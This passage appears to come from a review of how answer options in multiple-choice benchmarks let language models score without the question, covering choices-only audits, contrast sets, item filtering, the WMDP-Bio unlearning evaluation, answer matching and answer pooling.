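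To validate GPT-5 as the judge, the researchers labeled 271 items by hand. GPT-5 agreed with the labels 82% of the time (kappa 0.61), compared with 64% for always answering "not flawed". Because the labels record only whether two questions match, this agreement is evidence that GPT-5 can compare questions, but not that a mismatch reveals a shortcut or that a match rules one out.

The criterion makes a large difference to the results. The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks, including these:

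| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Counted as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| Social IQa | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |

The researchers conclude, probably correctly, that choices-only accuracy alone overstates the problem. But the fall from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA suggests that their criterion is too lenient. Answers in TruthfulQA often restate the question. Anyone can reconstruct the question from the options about the reflection in a lake, for example, so that item would pass. Yet picking the odd one out solves it, and most of the benchmark, with no idea of the question. A model that can work out the question may therefore not have needed it to answer. *BenchMarker*'s separate check for writing errors also found that TruthfulQA is the only benchmark where many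 correct answers combine elements repeated in the distractors, which is itself a cue.

The criterion may also miss shortcuts in HellaSwag. The trained classifiers found many cues in its endings, but the criterion finds shortcuts in only 14% of items. Such misses are more likely because the models answer before they guess the question. A model can pick an ending for its style and then describe the passage that the ending obviously continues.

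The criterion can also flag items wrongly. A model that rejects three options because they are factually false has used real knowledge, but the item still counts as flawed if the model guesses the wrong question. An item that the models get right by luck also counts as flawed. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two are right with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. The models failed on 51% of MMLU items. If they were guessing on all of those, they must have guessed on about 60% of items in total and been lucky on about 9%, which is the share that the criterion flags. Real models don't guess independently, so this calculation is rough, but it shows that luck could account for many of the flags.

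Models' accuracy on the flagged items supports the same conclusion. When ten models saw the questions, they averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items across all twelve benchmarks, whereas a usable shortcut should make the flagged items easier. On TruthfulQA, they scored 60% on flagged items and 78% on the rest, although only about 25 items were flagged.

Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, but this is only limited evidence that shortcuts don't affect the ranking. The flagged items made up about 12% of the total, and removing the same number at random didn't change the ranking either. The average scores ranged from 53.0% to 87.8%, so most positions were unlikely to change, although the top two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were only 0.4 points apart. And if the criterion misses most of the shortcuts in TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the items with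 those shortcuts were still included when the researchers ranked the models again.

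## Effects on benchmark scores and rankings, and attempted repairs

High choices-only accuracy does not prove that a model's ordinary score is inflated, because a model that can answer an item from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for natural language inference. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI's premises and hypotheses together. They then took 300 items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara.

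A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label when the premise was changed to make a different label correct. RoBERTa gave the new label 73% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing, so it did use the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% when the new premise implied a hypothesis that the old one had left undecided. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models given the full input may still rely on cues from one part of it, depending on the task and the data.

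### Do rankings depend on the options?

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same idea to multiple choice. They built a contrast set of paired items with the same options but different questions and correct answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is correct for one of the questions.

The pairs came from 7,611 existing questions in six commonsense datasets. Two questions could be paired if each one's correct answer meant roughly the same as one of the other's distractors, so both options are plausible for both questions. An algorithm then found the largest set of pairs in which no question appears twice, which gave 410 pairs, or 820 two-option items. A model that ignores the question can only score at chance (50%) on these items, because if it picks one option with probability p,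 it is right with probability p on one item of a pair and 1 − p on the other.

Twelve models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, answered the original questions and the contrast set with full prompts. A model that owed its rank to the options should have dropped in the second ranking, but none dropped markedly. To compare the rankings, Balepur and Rudinger used Kendall's tau:

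(pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings of the twelve models was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, only four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

Rankings can stay the same even when all the models rely on cues in the options. Suppose three models know 40%, 50% and 60% of the answers on a four-option benchmark and use cues to get half of the remaining items right. They score 70%, 75% and 80%. With random guessing they would have scored 55%, 62.5% and 70%, so the cues inflate every score by at least ten points. On a contrast set with two options per question, the cues are useless, but random guesses are right half the time, so the models score 70%, 75% and 80% again. Something like this could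 have happened in the experiment, because the models that ranked higher with full prompts also tended to do better from the options alone. The unchanged ranking in *BenchMarker* doesn't rule out a shared reliance on cues either.

More recent work suggests that models do differ in how much they gain from the answer options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a 2026 conference paper, compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options and finds that reasoning models are especially good at using them. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore rank these models too high.

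Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to measure how much the question contributes to each answer. They computed the score a model gives each option, usually a log-probability, with and without the question. This splits the gap between the model's top two options into a part present without the question and a part the question adds. They call a decision choice-sensitive if the first part is larger. On HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, roughly 20–40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, and 50–60% when it didn't and the model only scored each option's text.

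Cho and colleagues' claim that the options determine these selections independently of the question is too strong. If the gap is 2 without the question and the question adds 1, the decision counts as choice-sensitive even though the question favored the same option. The measure also can't distinguish a surface cue from knowledge about the options.

As a remedy, they propose scoring each option by how much the question raises its log-probability. They report that, unlike ordinary scores, this score stays stable when they modify the options. However, a raw difference in log-probability would favor options that start out unlikely. An option that rises from 1% to 2% gains 0.69 in natural logarithms, while one that starts at 90% can gain at most 0.11. This is presumably one reason the final metric, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, includes a normalization. The metric also requires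 access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

### When the absolute score matters

Rankings don't help much when the aim is to find out whether a model knows something at all. WMDP-Bio is a benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions on topics that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing looks like a failure of the safeguard. But Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that choosing the longest option gives the correct answer to 42% of the questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the figure at 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently.

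Farrell and colleagues tried to isolate real knowledge by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. Google's small model Gemma 2B did this for 172 questions. When the researchers removed the question text, it still did so for 39 of the 172. Consistently correct answers therefore rule out luck and a preference for certain letters, but not the use of cues in the options.

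O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. Before testing what these models knew, they had three other models answer WMDP-Bio from the options alone. The three scored between 50% and 55%. They then removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left a "robust" subset of 868.

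| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The overall score in the last row doesn't quite match its subset scores, which imply 39.3%.) The strongly filtered model scores 15 points above chance on the full benchmark but 10 points above chance on the robust subset, so the estimate of how much hazardous knowledge remains depends on which items are used.

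The robust subset may still contain shortcuts, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models failed to guess it. The models' overall scores imply they would get about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions right from the options alone. That is close to chance, but the questions were chosen using these same models, so another model might do better.

The removed questions seem to test knowledge of biology as well as guessing. Removing biology documents from the training data lowered accuracy on these questions by 17 points with the weak filter and 24 with the strong one, compared with about 9 on the robust subset. The removal should have made little difference if the models had answered from surface cues alone, such as length. The robust subset therefore probably leaves out some of the knowledge the benchmark is supposed to measure.

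O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models on 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, scoring each answer separately by its log-probability. On this test, the filtered models performed at chance. The same models' scores therefore suggest a fair amount of knowledge, a little or none, depending on the questions and the format.

### Filtering out items that models can guess

Balepur and colleagues (2024) recommended that benchmark designers report choices-only accuracy, include paired items with shared options, and write all of an item's options in the same way. Reporting choices-only accuracy reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. Ignoring the question doesn't help with paired items, but these are hard to produce in quantity. The matching procedure turned 7,611 questions into 820 items, each with only two options. Writing all options the same way would have helped HellaSwag,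 which has human-written endings and machine-written distractors, but it doesn't guarantee a fix, because options can also give away the answer in exams written entirely by people.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tested whether filtering could repair the Ukrainian judicial exams. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the 11,990 items eight times from the options alone, which were reshuffled each time. Ovcharov removed every item the model got right at least five times, which left 8,128 items. Random guessing would produce five or more right answers on only 2.7% of items. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with an expected 0.2 items from guessing.

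Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the filtered items, which is below chance because the filter kept items on which Haiku's favorite option was wrong. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right without the question. GoldenSwag failed in a similar way, when a trained classifier found cues that the prompted models had missed.

A model's preference for certain letters, or position habit, can lift its score above 25%. Before comparing models, Ovcharov corrected for this by subtracting from each model's accuracy the score its letter preferences alone would produce. Without the correction, Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29.2% would suggest that it was extracting something from the options, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29%.

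| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Expected from position habit | Difference in points (unrounded data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

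Of the eighteen models that took no part in the filtering, only the first four in the table scored more than 3.1 points above the accuracy their letter preferences alone would give. Ovcharov confirmed the result for GPT-5.6 and Sonnet with a second method, placing the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option at A equals the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. The four accuracies must then add up to 1. They added up to 1.43 for Sonnet and 2.01 for GPT-5.6.

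The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each item and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the text. But they were no better at guessing the answers to those items than to others. This is evidence against memorization of the answers by these two models, but Ovcharov didn't run the test on GPT-5.6.

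The uneven results suggest that some models benefit more from the options than others, but they don't prove that the ranking is wrong. GPT-5.6 answered about 96% of a sample of the filtered items correctly when it saw the questions. It may know the law well enough to answer correctly with or without them.

Filtering also makes a test harder. When Llama 3.3 70B saw the questions, it got 79% of a sample of rejected items right but only 54% of the items that the filter kept. Ovcharov advises using several models from different companies as filters, which would remove more cues but also more items. Even that would protect the test only against models that find the same cues as the filters.

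Rewriting the distractors didn't work well either. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other exam questions, so that every option was real law. On 197 items, Sonnet's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, probably because the new distractors resembled one another and made the correct answer the odd one out. Ovcharov considers this result as exploitable as the original, since one could do the opposite of what Sonnet does. But with four options, ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would be right only about 28% of the time (83.2% / 3), compared with 25% for random guessing. A method that identified the odd one out directly could do better.

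The legal benchmark LEXam had no measurable leak. It uses questions from Swiss university law exams, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items when they saw only the options. Each question lists several numbered statements, and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii", so the choices-only prompt hides all the legal content. A model that sees the full item could still judge the statements by how plausible they sound, without considering the facts of the case. Detecting that would require showing the statements and options without the rest of the question.

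### Free answers and pooled options

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In their method, answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

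They tested the method on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where a program can check whether two answers are equal. They used the program's grades for Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers as the ground truth. The table shows how closely several methods agreed with these grades, measured by Scott's π, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
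| Answer matching with the small model Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the highest likelihood | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the ground truth, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options. It may have used choices-only shortcuts, but it may also have guessed, eliminated options or checked each one against the question, as one can in the algebra item by substituting four sets of numbers. Answer matching also has an advantage by design, because the ground truth is whether the model's free answer is correct. The comparison shows that multiple choice is a poor measure of whether a model can produce an answer, but not how much of the gap comes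 from cues in the options. The 0.07 in the last row is a reason for caution about the biology models that scored at chance under a similar method, since they may know more than that method detects.

Replacing multiple choice with free answers also changes how models rank. On questions suited to free answers from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a graduate-level science benchmark), several open models fell in the ranking and some closed models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is because developers optimize the closed models for chat, where questions usually come without options.

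Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, then started over if their answer wasn't listed. A bigger problem is that many questions make no sense without their options or have several correct answers. Excluding these removed more than half of the items and shifted the mix toward science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

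Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make them harder to eliminate. Their method, answer pooling, takes several questions about the same passage or topic and puts all their options in one list. The model must assign one option to each question and can use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five answers under ordinary multiple choice is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. With a pool of 20 options it is

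1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1 / 1,860,480.

These odds apply only if the guesser can't tell which options belong to which question, but models usually can. On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages, 82–97% of their picks came from the question's own four options. A guesser who always recognized those four would again have odds of about 1 in 1,000.

Eltahir and colleagues found that pooling lowered accuracy for all eighteen models on every benchmark where they were tested. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. They attribute the lost accuracy to questions that models had been getting right by eliminating weak distractors. Some of the loss may instead occur because a pool can contain a second valid answer, which their check flagged for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. The order of the models changed little on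 text benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97) but more on image and video benchmarks (0.65 to 0.82). On one image benchmark, InternVL3-8B dropped from fourth of nine models to last.

Answer pooling needs no new questions, but it works only for benchmarks with several questions on a shared passage or topic, and it makes prompts longer. Its effect on choices-only shortcuts is unknown because Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages in one experiment but never the questions. A model can't assign the pooled options reliably if it ignores the questions, but if correct options tend to be longer, it could use length to pick out likely answers and then match them to the questions by topic.
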